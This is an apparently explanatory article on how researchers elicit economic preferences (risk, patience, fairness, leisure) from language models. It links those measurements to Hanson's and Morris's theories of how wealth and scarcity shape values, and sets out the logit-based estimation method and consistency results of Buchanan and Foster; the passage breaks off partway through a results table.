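# Economic preferences measured in language models, and how they respond to simulated scarcity and wealth

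## What it means to measure a language model's economic preferences

In economics, a preference is how a person ranks the options open to her, as revealed by her choices. Economists usually infer preferences by offering people choices, such as between a sure $50 and a gamble, or between $100 today and $120 next year, rather than by asking about them directly. In the last few years, researchers have given the same kinds of choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one of the first such studies, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) ran four experiments on GPT-3.

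In such an experiment, the model outputs a letter or a number, and inferring a preference from that output takes some care. An elicited preference is one that a researcher infers from a model's choices in a designed task. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything or minds losing a gamble. Saying that a model "chose" option A means only that it output A when it could have output B.

### How a model produces an answer

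A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, given everything that came before (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, *LLMs4All*, 2025). A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model.

Suppose a prompt describes two investments, A and B, and ends with "I choose Option". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw one token at random. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) base their measurements on this single step because one letter is enough to complete the economic choice. For a longer answer, the model adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the calculation.

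The most obvious reason one prompt can produce different answers is that the model draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the logit for "A" is one point higher than the logit for "B", and these are the only two possible tokens, the model prints A about 73 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, 88 times at 0.5 and 62 times at 2. At zero it prints A every time. A single reply at an ordinary temperature is therefore weak evidence of how the model tends to answer, so researchers repeat the question. Horton makes the related point that a model's answer is not a sort of average of everything in its training text. A model trained on millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1 would return numbers from across the range rather than keep answering 0.5.

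Chance explains only part of the variation in a model's choices. If a researcher lists B before A, or writes "stake" instead of "bet", the model processes a different text and may compute different scores. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by wording, order or format while the economic options stay the same.

### Instruction training and personas

A model trained only to predict text continues a question about gambles as a document might, which could mean adding more questions instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, and this produces the familiar helpful assistant. In the most common method, people rate the model's replies, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its replies get high predicted ratings.

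This further training seems to affect economic choices. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their further-trained versions predicted more than 10,000 real human decisions. In bargaining, negotiation and other multi-round games, the base models won by nearly ten to one. The trained versions predicted people better in one-shot textbook games and choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training pulls models towards the answers that theory recommends. People come fairly close to those answers in simple one-off problems, but depart from them when they can return favours or punish slights. The study tested how well models predict people, so it does not directly measure the models' own preferences, but it gives good reason not to assume that an assistant's choices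 simply reflect human writing.

A persona is a character or identity that a prompt assigns to a model, or that the model takes on from context. A single sentence can be enough to assign one. When Horton put "You only care about fairness between players" before a question about dividing money, the most capable GPT-3 model changed its answers accordingly. He observes that such a model has no fixed persona, which was useful to him because he could use one model to simulate socialists, libertarians and people in between. It also makes the model's own preferences harder to identify, because the assistant that answers when nobody assigns a role is also a product of training.

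### Four preferences, and three readings of a choice

Most of the experiments concern four preferences that people also show in everyday choices. A driver can pay more for insurance that covers all damage, or pay less and cover the first $1,000 herself. She is risk averse if she chooses full cover even though the extra premium is more than the damage she would otherwise pay for on average. A worker can take a small bonus now or a larger one next year. His time discounting, the value a reward loses through waiting, is measured by how much larger the later bonus must be for him to wait for it. When two friends see a $20 note on the pavement, how much the one who picks it up gives the other is a test of fairness. An employee offered a Saturday shift at a higher rate has to weigh the pay against the free time.

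None of these has a right answer that a more capable chooser would find. This point is central to Buchanan and Foster's argument. They argue that where economic ends conflict, "no choice is correct in the abstract", and that a model that reasons well can still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. Tests of preference therefore lack the answer key that ordinary tests of a model's ability have, and it is easy to slip from one kind of test into the other without noticing.

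Take a single gamble. Option A pays $50 for certain. Option B pays $110 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that it is worth $55 on average. A researcher could put it to a model in these wordings:

- "Choose A or B. Reply with one letter."
- "You are a retired bus driver who has never placed a bet. Choose A or B."
- "Which option has the higher expected payoff, A or B?"

Suppose the replies are A, A and B. They do not contradict one another. The question about expected payoff is arithmetic, and A would be the wrong answer. The bus driver's answer reflects what the model has learned about retired bus drivers, or about stories featuring them, and it might help someone predict how such people behave. Only the bare request leaves the trade-off between safety and money open, so only that reply is evidence of the model's default, which is what it does when the instructions do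 not settle the matter.

In practice, a model's default behaviour, the role it has been given and its calculations are hard to separate. A model given only the gamble may treat it as a maths problem and calculate the expected value, and an economist would then record it as indifferent to risk. A later, enlarged version of Horton's paper reports what five models would accept in place of a chance of winning or losing $50, at 19 different probabilities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, all now well behind the strongest systems, mostly gave the expected value. When the prompt described them as "very bad at math", they shifted to a pattern that psychologists have found in people, overvaluing small chances of winning and undervaluing near-certain wins, with the reverse for losses. A researcher who had tried only one of these prompts could have reported either pattern as the models'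 preference, depending on which prompt it was.

### Two early studies

In January 2023, Horton proposed using language models to learn about people. Economists have long reasoned about *homo economicus*, an imaginary, perfectly rational person. Horton proposed a counterpart, *homo silicus*, which is a language model that a researcher gives money, information and opinions and then places in a scenario. He names a 2022 study by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, which reproduced several human experiments with GPT-3, as the closest earlier work.

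Horton's main experiment used choices that Charness and Rabin had given human subjects in 2002. They are variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. In one variant, the decider receives $400 either way and chooses only whether the other player gets $400 or $750. Among the human subjects, 31% chose the equal payoffs and 68% gave the other player more. The strongest GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, picked the larger total across the scenarios when it had no persona. When told to care only about fairness, it picked the more equal split, except where that left both players with nothing and wasted $1,000. Personas hardly changed the choices of the weaker GPT-3 models, which nearly always chose the option on the left. That option was also the selfish one, so Horton could not tell whether the models were selfish or had simply printed whichever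 option came first.

In another experiment, the model judged whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm, and its verdict varied with the political views in the prompt and the size of the increase. Another had 100 simulated respondents divide a road-safety budget. One allocation, which no respondent picked under neutral wording, became the most common choice when the prompt presented it as the existing budget. This is a large framing effect, and people show it too. In the last experiment, a simulated employer facing a minimum wage hired dishwashers with more experience, as real employers had in Horton's own field experiment.

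GPT-3 was not simply reciting Charness and Rabin's published figures. When Horton asked it what fractions of their subjects had chosen "left" in four of the scenarios, it answered 59, 57, 43 and 16%, but the true figures are 31, 78, 100 and 52%. The training text may still have taught GPT-3 how people in economics experiments tend to behave, and Horton expected this problem to grow as models improved.

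Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *A Turing Test*, published in PNAS in February 2024. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 play six standard games, 30 times in each role, and compared their play with that of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students. Because a chatbot can't be paid, they asked it how it would play. For their version of the Turing test, they drew one move from the chatbot and one from the human records, then compared how common each was among humans. GPT-4 did better than a randomly chosen person, and GPT-3.5 did worse. The test is odd, as Mei and colleagues partly concede in a footnote, because a player who always makes the most common human move can never lose. Passing therefore shows that GPT-4's moves were typical, but doesn't establish that it behaves like a person.

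The chatbots' choices in the games are more informative. GPT-4 offered an even split every time it had money to divide. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 76.7% for GPT-3.5 and 45.1% for people. Across the games, both chatbots played roughly as if they gave the partner's payoff the same weight as their own. Assigned roles changed their choices here too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. As the responder, GPT-4 would mostly accept as little as $1 out of $100 in the role of a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 in the role of a legislator.

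One of the six games shows how hard the three readings are to separate. In the bomb risk game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them holds a hidden bomb. Opening *k* boxes pays *k* × (100 − *k*)/100 on average, which is highest at *k* = 50. Both chatbots mostly opened 50, and Mei and colleagues describe GPT-4 as neutral towards risk. GPT-4 may be risk-neutral by default, but a model would also answer 50 if it calculated the best average payoff, or if it imitated people, because 50 was also the human players' most common choice.

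A follow-up, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), compared models from four families with the same human data. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, every model except DeepSeek's would accept lower offers than people would. The GPT model passed the Turing test in every game, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's each failed in one and Llama's failed in two. Because results differed this much across four models, a finding about "language models" in general needs at least a list of the models tested.

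### From imitating people to deciding for them

Horton proposed "using LLMs as an indirect way to study humans." A model is useful for this to the extent that it behaves like the people it stands in for. Mei and colleagues already had a second purpose, to learn how these systems behave before anyone entrusts them with decisions. Matthew Jackson, one of the four researchers, repeated the point in *A test of AI personalities and behavior*, the Santa Fe Institute's news brief on the study.

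By 2026 this second purpose had become a research programme of its own. Buchanan and Foster start from models that negotiate for a client, summarise the information behind a loan or advise a household on its savings. The client cannot specify in advance how much risk she would accept in every situation, so the model follows its default where her instructions don't apply. If many clients use the same model in the same market, its default also influences who gets what. The client needs to know what the model will do in situations her instructions don't cover, and whether it would do the same tomorrow under a slightly different prompt. Showing that the model resembles the average student or is good at arithmetic does not answer these questions.

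The first of two questions is therefore whether these preferences are stable. A model with unstable preferences can lose its client money. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until the money runs out. Buchanan and Foster found few such cycles in the risk choices they studied, but they found that the way a menu presents its options can change how strongly a model favours one of them.

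The other question is whether a model's preferences change with wealth. Era theories hold that human values change with how a society makes its living, whether by foraging, farming or industry, and some researchers have begun to test models by making them rich or poor. A model's wealth exists only as a statement in a prompt or as supplies in a simulation, which raises the same difficulty as the bus driver example. A model that turns cautious after reading that it has $12 left may be showing how its default preferences respond to scarcity, or it may be playing a poor person as its training text describes one.

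## What theories of economic eras predict about wealth and preferences

Two recent theories of economic eras come from Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, and Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian. Both divide the human past into foraging, farming and industry, and both expect values to change again in the next era. They disagree about why values change, which affects what researchers can learn by telling a language model that it is rich or poor.

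### Hanson's foragers and farmers

Hanson set out his account in a series of blog posts in October 2010. For most of their existence, humans lived in small bands that hunted and gathered. When some took up farming, about ten thousand years ago, they needed habits that did not come naturally, such as long hours of dull work, obedience to superiors, fidelity in marriage and courage in war. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ten thousand years is long enough for some genetic and cultural adaptation, but too short for people to adapt fully. Farmers kept many of their old inclinations, which social pressure had to restrain.

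Hanson thinks the pressure worked through fear. In a post reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Past*, he traces that fear to religions with angry gods who punished wrongdoers, and to dense settlements whose members could credibly threaten to shut an offender out. Such threats frighten a family that may not survive the winter more than a family with plenty of food. As industry made people richer, the threats became less frightening and people drifted back towards what felt natural. They worked less, shared more, deferred less to authority and relaxed their sexual rules. Hanson makes an exception for schools and workplaces, which still rank people and order them about, because he thinks industrial incomes depend on it.

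Hanson cites the World Values Survey as evidence. It asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, family and authority, and the answers from rich and poor countries differ roughly as foragers and farmers do in his description. For *Staying Like Foragers*, a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each change as a move towards forager habits, towards farmer habits or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89% of those from the last hundred years went towards forager habits, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726. This test is less convincing than the survey because the same models chose the changes and scored them, and they may have learned the forager and farmer categories from Hanson's own posts.

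The theory also implies that a fall in wealth per person would favor a return to farmer values. In *Keynes' Forager Future*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a 1930 essay in which John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. Keynes imagined people who worked fifteen hours a week, enjoyed the present and no longer admired the love of money. Hanson calls these forager ideals and expects any such period to be temporary, because wealth per person stays high only until some technology lets population grow faster than wealth. He suggests that this technology could be the "em", a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Ems could multiply by copying, and he expects most of them to earn little more than subsistence, which would "put a huge premium on reviving farmer-like norms and ideals."

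In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a review of Morris's book, Hanson calls both foragers and farmers "literally dirt poor". Foragers did not hold farmer values, so poverty alone can't produce those values. In Hanson's account, poverty produces them only where a farming culture has norms and can use people's fear to enforce them.

A 2017 revision, also in Panickssery's collection, gives safety a larger role. When a forager band felt secure, its members settled disputes by talking, displayed empathy and tried new things. When famine or a rival group threatened them, they relied on personal strength and allies, and demanded conformity. People tend to switch towards the talkative, collective way of life as conditions become richer and safer, though some switch sooner than others.

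This version better fits Hanson's observation in the Keynes post that the lower classes of today's rich countries have moved furthest from marriage, religion and full-time work. If poverty simply preserved farmer values, they should have moved least. Hanson's explanation is that they can rely on other people to share with them. If he is right, people's values depend on how threatened they feel, and income is only a rough guide to that.

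### Morris's three kinds of energy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argues that people's values depend on whether they get their energy from wild plants and animals, from domesticated ones, or from coal, oil and gas. Each source favours a certain way of organising society, which in turn rewards certain values. He describes foragers as egalitarian and quite tolerant of violence, farmers as hierarchical and less tolerant of it, and fossil-fuel users as favouring most kinds of equality and being very intolerant of violence.

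Ian Morris thinks that a new source of energy changes which behaviour works best, but not people's character (interview in Wiblin and Harris, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, 2022). Farming societies needed roads, ports and irrigation, and top-down organisation prevailed as the way to build them. In nineteenth-century Britain, people came to think that a wider franchise would help the country use its new wealth. By the end of the century, anyone who defended slavery or opposed votes for women was starting to look like a crackpot.

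Morris limits his comparison to hierarchy and violence. He suspects that most other values follow the same pattern, and says that critics could challenge his argument by finding some that don't. Attitudes to risk and delay could therefore be used to test his theory, but he makes no prediction about either.

In *The Evolution of Value Systems*, the economist Alberto Bisin (2017) examines a statistical test in which Morris compares the share of a country's output that comes from outside agriculture with its people's scores on a scale from traditional to secular values. The two rise together, but the non-agricultural share accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in values (R² = 0.24). Even this relationship seems to come from a few countries where agriculture still makes up more than a fifth of the economy. Among industrial countries, values vary widely.

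Bisin also questions the direction of cause. He argues, for example, that patience, a strong work ethic and a taste for enterprise helped bring about industrial production in England. If patience is partly a cause of industrial wealth, a finding that richer societies are more patient would fit Morris's theory and its opposite equally well. Morris concedes part of the general point. He told Wiblin and Harris that the correlations are very strong but that there is "a lot of room still to argue" about causes.

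Other critics object to the broad categories. In a response printed in the book, the classicist Richard Seaford offered classical Athens as a farming society that doesn't fit the pattern. According to Pitetti's review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2017), Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires. Pitetti thinks Morris simplified too much. Morris's reply is partly convincing for a history covering twenty thousand years, but a theory that allows exceptions as large as Athens gives little guidance about what one person, or one language model, will do in a game.

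Hanson and Morris also disagree about how foragers viewed violence. Hanson lists discomfort with war among forager attitudes, and expects less war and cruelty as people drift back to those attitudes. Morris describes foragers as quite tolerant of violence. If Morris is right, Hanson can't explain the strong modern dislike of violence as a return to forager values. A reader commenting on *Forage vs Farm Future* made a similar objection, citing Steven Pinker's argument that violence was much worse in the past.

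### Changing minds and losing societies

Wealth could change a society's values in two ways. First, people may respond to their circumstances. A woman who becomes richer and safer may come to value leisure more and obedience less. The second way is selection between societies. Those whose values suit their way of living grow, win wars and attract imitators, while others shrink or are conquered. After enough generations, most surviving societies hold similar values, even if few individuals ever changed their minds.

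In his review of Morris, Hanson separates selection from the effect of wealth on people's values. He accepts selection as an explanation for the foraging and farming eras, which lasted a long time and left people so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another. He doubts it for the industrial era, which has lasted fewer than a dozen generations. Most people in it are rich enough that scarcity causes little selection, and its wars have been too small and rare to make much difference. He adds that little of the change in values recorded by the World Values Survey comes from successful nations displacing others. Individuals change their values during their lives, to a substantial extent because they get richer, and Hanson concludes that human values are conditional on wealth.

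Low birth rates are hard to explain if selection produced industrial values, because a society that raises too few children doesn't look well adapted. According to Hanson, Morris replies that the long-run effects of low fertility have yet to appear, and that the rich might still win out if brain emulations of them become common. Hanson finds it hard to believe that low fertility is an adaptation to produce that outcome.

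One of Morris's own illustrations fits the first mechanism better. On a research trip to Kenya as a graduate student, he and a companion were determined not to have underpaid locals carry their belongings, as colonial anthropologists had. But they couldn't fend for themselves, so they hired local women to fetch water and cook. Their behaviour changed within a single trip rather than over generations of competition. Pitetti also denies that the trip was a move between eras, because Kenya is part of the same fossil-fuel economy as England.

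A prompt can imitate only the first mechanism. A researcher can tell a model that its savings have run out, or that its barn is full, and compare its choices. The model's parameters, the numbers set by its training, don't change, and no rival societies rise or fall. Even the imitation of the first mechanism is weak, because Hanson's account depends on fear and telling a model about hunger doesn't make it hungry.

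Training loosely resembles selection, because the habits that last are the ones that suited the people who rated the model's replies. But the raters judge replies, and a model doesn't starve if it saves too little. The resemblance would be close only if a model's choices about saving, sharing and work determined whether it, or copies of it, continued to exist. A model could also pick up the values of an economic era more directly, from training text whose writers held those values or described them in others.

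### What each theory predicts

Neither Hanson nor Morris was writing about games for language models, so some of the predictions in the table are inferences from their theories. "Stated" means that the author makes the claim in roughly these terms about people or societies. "Inferred" means that the claim follows from something he says plus an added assumption, and "open" means that the theory does not settle the question. Hanson's two columns compare people who feel poor and threatened with people who feel rich and safe. Morris's theory is about energy rather than individual wealth, so his columns compare farming societies with fossil-fuel societies, which have more energy.

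| Preference | Hanson: scarcity | Hanson: abundance | Morris: farming | Morris: fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | More caution (inferred) | More willingness to experiment (inferred) | Open | Open |
| Patience | More self-control and saving (stated) | More living in the moment (stated) | Open | Open |
| Sharing | Less sharing, more acceptance of inequality (stated) | More sharing and redistribution (stated) | Unequal splits more acceptable (inferred) | More equal splits (inferred) |
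| Leisure | Longer and harder work (stated) | Shorter hours, more play (stated) | Open | Open |

Even the "stated" cells are about norms and habits that build up over years. Applying them to a single choice in an experiment requires the further assumption that the habits appear as soon as the circumstances do.

The predictions about risk are based on Hanson's remarks that people stick with what has worked before when they feel unsafe and explore new possibilities when they feel safe. He was writing about social behaviour, so his remarks may not apply to bets on a coin. Standard expected-utility theory also gives poor people a reason to turn down gambles, because a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. A model that became cautious when told it was poor would therefore be weak evidence for Hanson's view.

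Leisure is a similar case, because economists already expect people to take more free time as they grow richer, which they call the income effect. Hanson adds a reason why the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted has not arrived. People also work to outdo one another, and they can't all satisfy that wish however rich everyone becomes.

The table simplifies the predictions about sharing. Hanson notes that farmers had less need for redistribution because their food supply was more reliable. A hunter who may come home with nothing has good reason to support a rule that everyone shares, however poor the band is. Low income and uncertain income could therefore have opposite effects on support for sharing, and a prompt with only "you are poor" doesn't specify which one the model faces. In Morris's theory, farming societies capture less energy than fossil-fuel societies and value equality less, but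 foragers capture the least energy and still value equality.

The patience row is the most informative because Hanson's theory goes against the usual finding there. He argues that scarcity strengthens farmer norms, which include self-control and saving for the future, but many studies describe poor people as less willing to wait for a reward. *Consequences of Poverty on Economic Decision-Making* reports this claim, along with evidence that poor people are more reluctant to take risks for a gain. It also warns against assuming that poverty itself causes either tendency, since the stress and mental load that accompany it may also affect choices. Hanson could answer that a norm of saving is strongest where people are tempted not to save. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because it would then fit both patient and impatient poor people.

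Impatience among the poor may reflect the risk of never receiving a later reward rather than their values. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a general rule that one should wait for a reward as long as it grows faster than one's discount rate, and collect it when the two rates become equal. The discount rate includes any risk of never receiving the reward. Suppose a woman can have $100 now or $120 in a year, and discounts the later payment only because the payer may disappear. If that risk is a continuous 10% a year, the later payment is worth 120 × e^(−0.10), or about $109, and she should wait. At 25% a year, it is worth about $93, and she should take the $100.

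Her values are the same in both cases. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that the "impatience of the poor" can be a rational response to such hazards and to the need to keep consumption above a minimum. Telling a model that it is destitute may also lead it to treat the later payment as unreliable, unless the prompt says the payment is certain.

### What short-run scarcity does to people

Experiments on people have tested a fast version of the first mechanism, in which a shortage changes someone's choices without changing their culture. Much of this work follows the scarcity theory of the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* describes the theory as making two claims. The first is that a shortage occupies people's minds and leaves less capacity for other thinking. The second is that it focuses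 their attention on the scarce resource, so they manage it well but overlook other things, such as the interest rate on a payday loan.

Jason Collins's web chapter *Scarcity* describes an experiment that Mani and colleagues published in 2013. Shoppers at a New Jersey mall imagined that their car needed a repair, then solved abstract reasoning puzzles. When the repair cost $300, rich and poor shoppers did equally well. When it cost $3,000, the rich did as well as before, but the scores of the poor fell by the equivalent of 13 to 14 IQ points. This resembles giving a language model a prompt about money, but the scenario affected only people for whom such a bill would be a real problem, and a model has no finances of its own for the prompt to remind it of.

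The result is disputed. Wicherts and Scholten objected in 2013 that it appeared only because the researchers had split the shoppers into rich and poor groups instead of using each person's income. Mani and colleagues found the effect again when they pooled three experiments. They had also found that sugarcane farmers in India did worse on cognitive tests before the harvest, when money was tight, than after it.

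In 2012 Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir simulated poverty in games. In one experiment, "poor" players received fewer shots in a computer game than "rich" players. The poor players used their shots carefully and scored more points per shot, but when they could borrow shots from later rounds, they borrowed too much and did worse overall. Players who were short of time in a trivia game also borrowed too much. This kind of poverty is more like a simulation with limited supplies than a sentence in a prompt telling a model it is poor, because running out affected the player's score.

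Some of these findings have held up, but the first experiment, on mental fatigue, failed when Camerer and colleagues repeated it in 2018. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then reran all their original studies in *An exercise in self-replication* (2019). The five studies included 13 main tests, and the new samples were much larger, according to Replication Index's *A Z-Curve Analysis of a Self-Replication* (2021). Scarcity again led to greater focus and over-borrowing. The fatigue result was the opposite of the original, according to a passage from the paper quoted in FORRT's replication entry *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*. These reruns make the over-borrowing result more credible, although independent replications would be stronger evidence.

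The wider record of scarcity research is worse. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies that had originally found statistically significant results, and Collins reports that only four of the repeats did so again. Some of the other 16 effects may still be real, since a replication can miss a small effect. But a single published finding about scarcity in people is a poor standard for judging a language model.

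Carvalho and colleagues (2016) compared low-income households before and after payday, when they had different amounts of cash but the same culture and long-run prospects. According to Collins, payday changed how people chose between sooner and later sums of money, but not their risk taking, their performance on cognitive tests or the quality of their decisions. A household short of cash has a practical reason to want money early, so a shift confined to choices about money doesn't necessarily mean a change in patience.

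In the other study, Mellis and colleagues (2018) had 120 people with obesity read a story about suddenly losing income. According to *Tunneling, cognitive load and time orientation and their relations with dietary behavior*, a review of research on financial scarcity, the story made them discount future money and food more steeply. Reading about poverty can therefore affect people too, at least in one small online experiment with an unusual group.

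Over-borrowing and steeper discounting are both evidence against Hanson's prediction about patience, but neither is a fair test of it. His farmers learned self-control from religion and social pressure over many years, while the people in these experiments were short of shots in a game or imagined income for a few minutes. The evidence on risk is weaker still, because the change in cash around payday is small and lasts only days. A prompt can describe destitution, and if a model becomes much more cautious after reading it, the payday study can't show whether destitute people would too.

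## How a preference is estimated from a model's choices

Testing whether poverty makes a model more cautious requires a measure of its caution. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster built one from choices between investments. Their prompt asks the model to choose a portfolio for the year and reply with one letter. In their sample menu, option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how much returns typically vary around their average, so B pays more on average but is riskier.

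### From logits to probabilities

Softmax, the fixed formula that converts logits into probabilities, divides each logit by the temperature, raises *e* to that power, and divides each result by the sum of all of them. If A and B are the only possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the temperature, τ, and the gap *g* between the two logits:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/τ))

At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 between the two options' logits gives the higher option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), the 73% quoted earlier. Halving the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the gap, so the probability rises to 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. The option with the higher logit is more likely at any temperature.

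Economists have long used the softmax formula to model people's choices. A commuter may take the bus on Monday and drive on Tuesday, though neither the fare nor the traffic has changed. A random utility model explains this by giving each option a steady value plus a random shock that the researcher can't see, and the commuter takes whichever option has the higher total that day. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax is exactly the conditional logit, the version of this model that comes from McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

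To prove the formula above, let each option's total utility be its logit plus τ times a shock. The shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock below *x* is e^(−e^(−*x*)). The model chooses A if B's shock is smaller than A's shock plus *g*/τ. If A's shock is *a*, this happens with probability e^(−e^(−(*a* + *g*/τ))). The probability of choosing A is the average of this expression over the distribution of *a*. Substituting *t* = e^(−*a*) turns that average into the integral of e^(−*Kt*) from zero to infinity, where *K* = 1 + e^(−*g*/τ). The integral equals 1/*K*, which is the formula. The same steps work for a whole vocabulary of tokens.

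A researcher studying people sees only their choices and has to infer the steady values behind them. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that choices alone can't separate the size of those values from the amount of noise. When the subject is a language model, the researcher sets the temperature and can sometimes record the logits.

The proof applies to any choice of next token, including one between "cat" and "dog" in a children's story, so it doesn't establish that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test separately whether the logits behave like the values a consistent chooser would assign to its options.

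The random term doesn't have to come from temperature either. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a similar formula to choices made at a temperature of zero, where softmax adds no randomness. In that case, the random term represents whatever differences between the dilemmas the fitted utility omits.

### From a logit gap to a risk attitude

A logit gap on one menu shows how strongly the model favours one portfolio over another. To estimate a risk aversion that applies to other menus, a researcher has to assume a formula for how return and risk combine. A common textbook formula scores a portfolio as its expected return minus half of risk aversion times the variance (the square of the standard deviation). In the sample menu, B has 0.07 more expected return than A and 0.03 more variance (0.04 against 0.01). The two score equally when 0.07 equals half of risk aversion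 times 0.03, which gives a risk aversion of about 4.7. Anyone less risk averse than that should choose B.

Buchanan and Foster use a different formula:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. When β is zero, only the expected return matters. The expression in brackets is 125 for option A and 544 for option B, so a chooser is indifferent when β is 7/419, or about 0.017, and prefers B when β is lower. The highest of the twelve estimates is 0.011, so according to the fitted formula, all twelve models prefer B.

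The two scales are easy to confuse. Without the μ² term, which is small for most of these portfolios, the paper's estimates correspond to a risk aversion of roughly 0.6 to 2.3 on the textbook scale.

The paper's formula also has the known flaw that higher returns eventually reduce the investor's utility. It sets the utility of a return of *x* at *x* − β*x*², which starts to fall once *x* exceeds 1/(2β). At the highest estimate of β, this threshold is a return of 44%, which the riskiest portfolios in the experiment would often exceed. Buchanan and Foster treat the formula as an approximation, and it accounts for 89 to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps they could observe.

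Another parameter, κ, measures how many logits the gap grows by for each extra unit of utility. It strongly affects how often a model chooses the option it prefers. On the sample menu, the estimates for Google's Gemma 4 imply that it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time, while those for Mistral's Ministral 3 imply only 55%. These figures exclude any effect of the order of the options.

### Reading open models and sampling closed ones

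Seven of the twelve models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters. Buchanan and Foster could run these models themselves and read the logits for A and B directly, with one calculation per prompt.

The researchers presented every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped, to remove any bias towards the first option. Suppose a model favours whichever option is labelled A by 1 logit, and favours a particular portfolio by 2 logits. A's logit minus B's is then 3 when that portfolio is A and −1 when it is B. Half the difference between these two values is 2, which is the preference without the bias.

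A regression then finds the weights on return and on σ² + μ² that best account for the corrected gaps. The weight on return is κ, and β is the other weight divided by κ, with the sign reversed. The menus came from a grid of 170 portfolios, with returns from 2 to 18% and standard deviations from 10 to 55%. For each open model, Buchanan and Foster selected 680 menus in which neither option had both the higher return and the lower risk. They also limited the correlation between differences in return and differences in risk so that the regression could separate the two effects.

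OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameters of the other five models, so Buchanan and Foster presented 400 menus in both orders, with 20 queries per menu, and found the values of κ and β that made the observed answers most likely. This is the standard method with human subjects. It yields less information from each menu, because a model that answers B all 20 times could have a 95% chance of choosing B or a 99.99% chance. Menus on which the model is nearly indifferent are the most useful.

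*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the question. Buchanan and Foster reduce the problem by starting an open model's reply with "I choose Option", so that a letter is the natural continuation. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B still gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B.

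### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster tested each model against six conditions that economists usually place on a consistent chooser:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the letters on the menu.
- Monotonicity: it is more likely to choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than one that is worse on both counts.
- Continuity: as one portfolio improves gradually from worse to better than another, the model passes through a point of indifference.
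- Transitivity: if it prefers the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third.
- Reflexivity: if A and B are the same portfolio, it chooses each half the time.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B doesn't change the odds between them.

Every model scored perfectly on monotonicity and continuity. Most also did well on completeness and transitivity, but Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 on transitivity, meaning its choices formed a cycle in about one in seven of the relevant sets of three options. (In their discussion, Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest score, overlooking Haiku.) Some of Haiku's cycles may be due to chance, since its preferences were estimated from 25 answers per comparison.

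The table gives the risk estimates and the scores on the two tests that caused the most trouble. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Access | β (risk aversion) | κ (logits per unit of utility) | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | Open | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
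| Ministral 3 8B | Open | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
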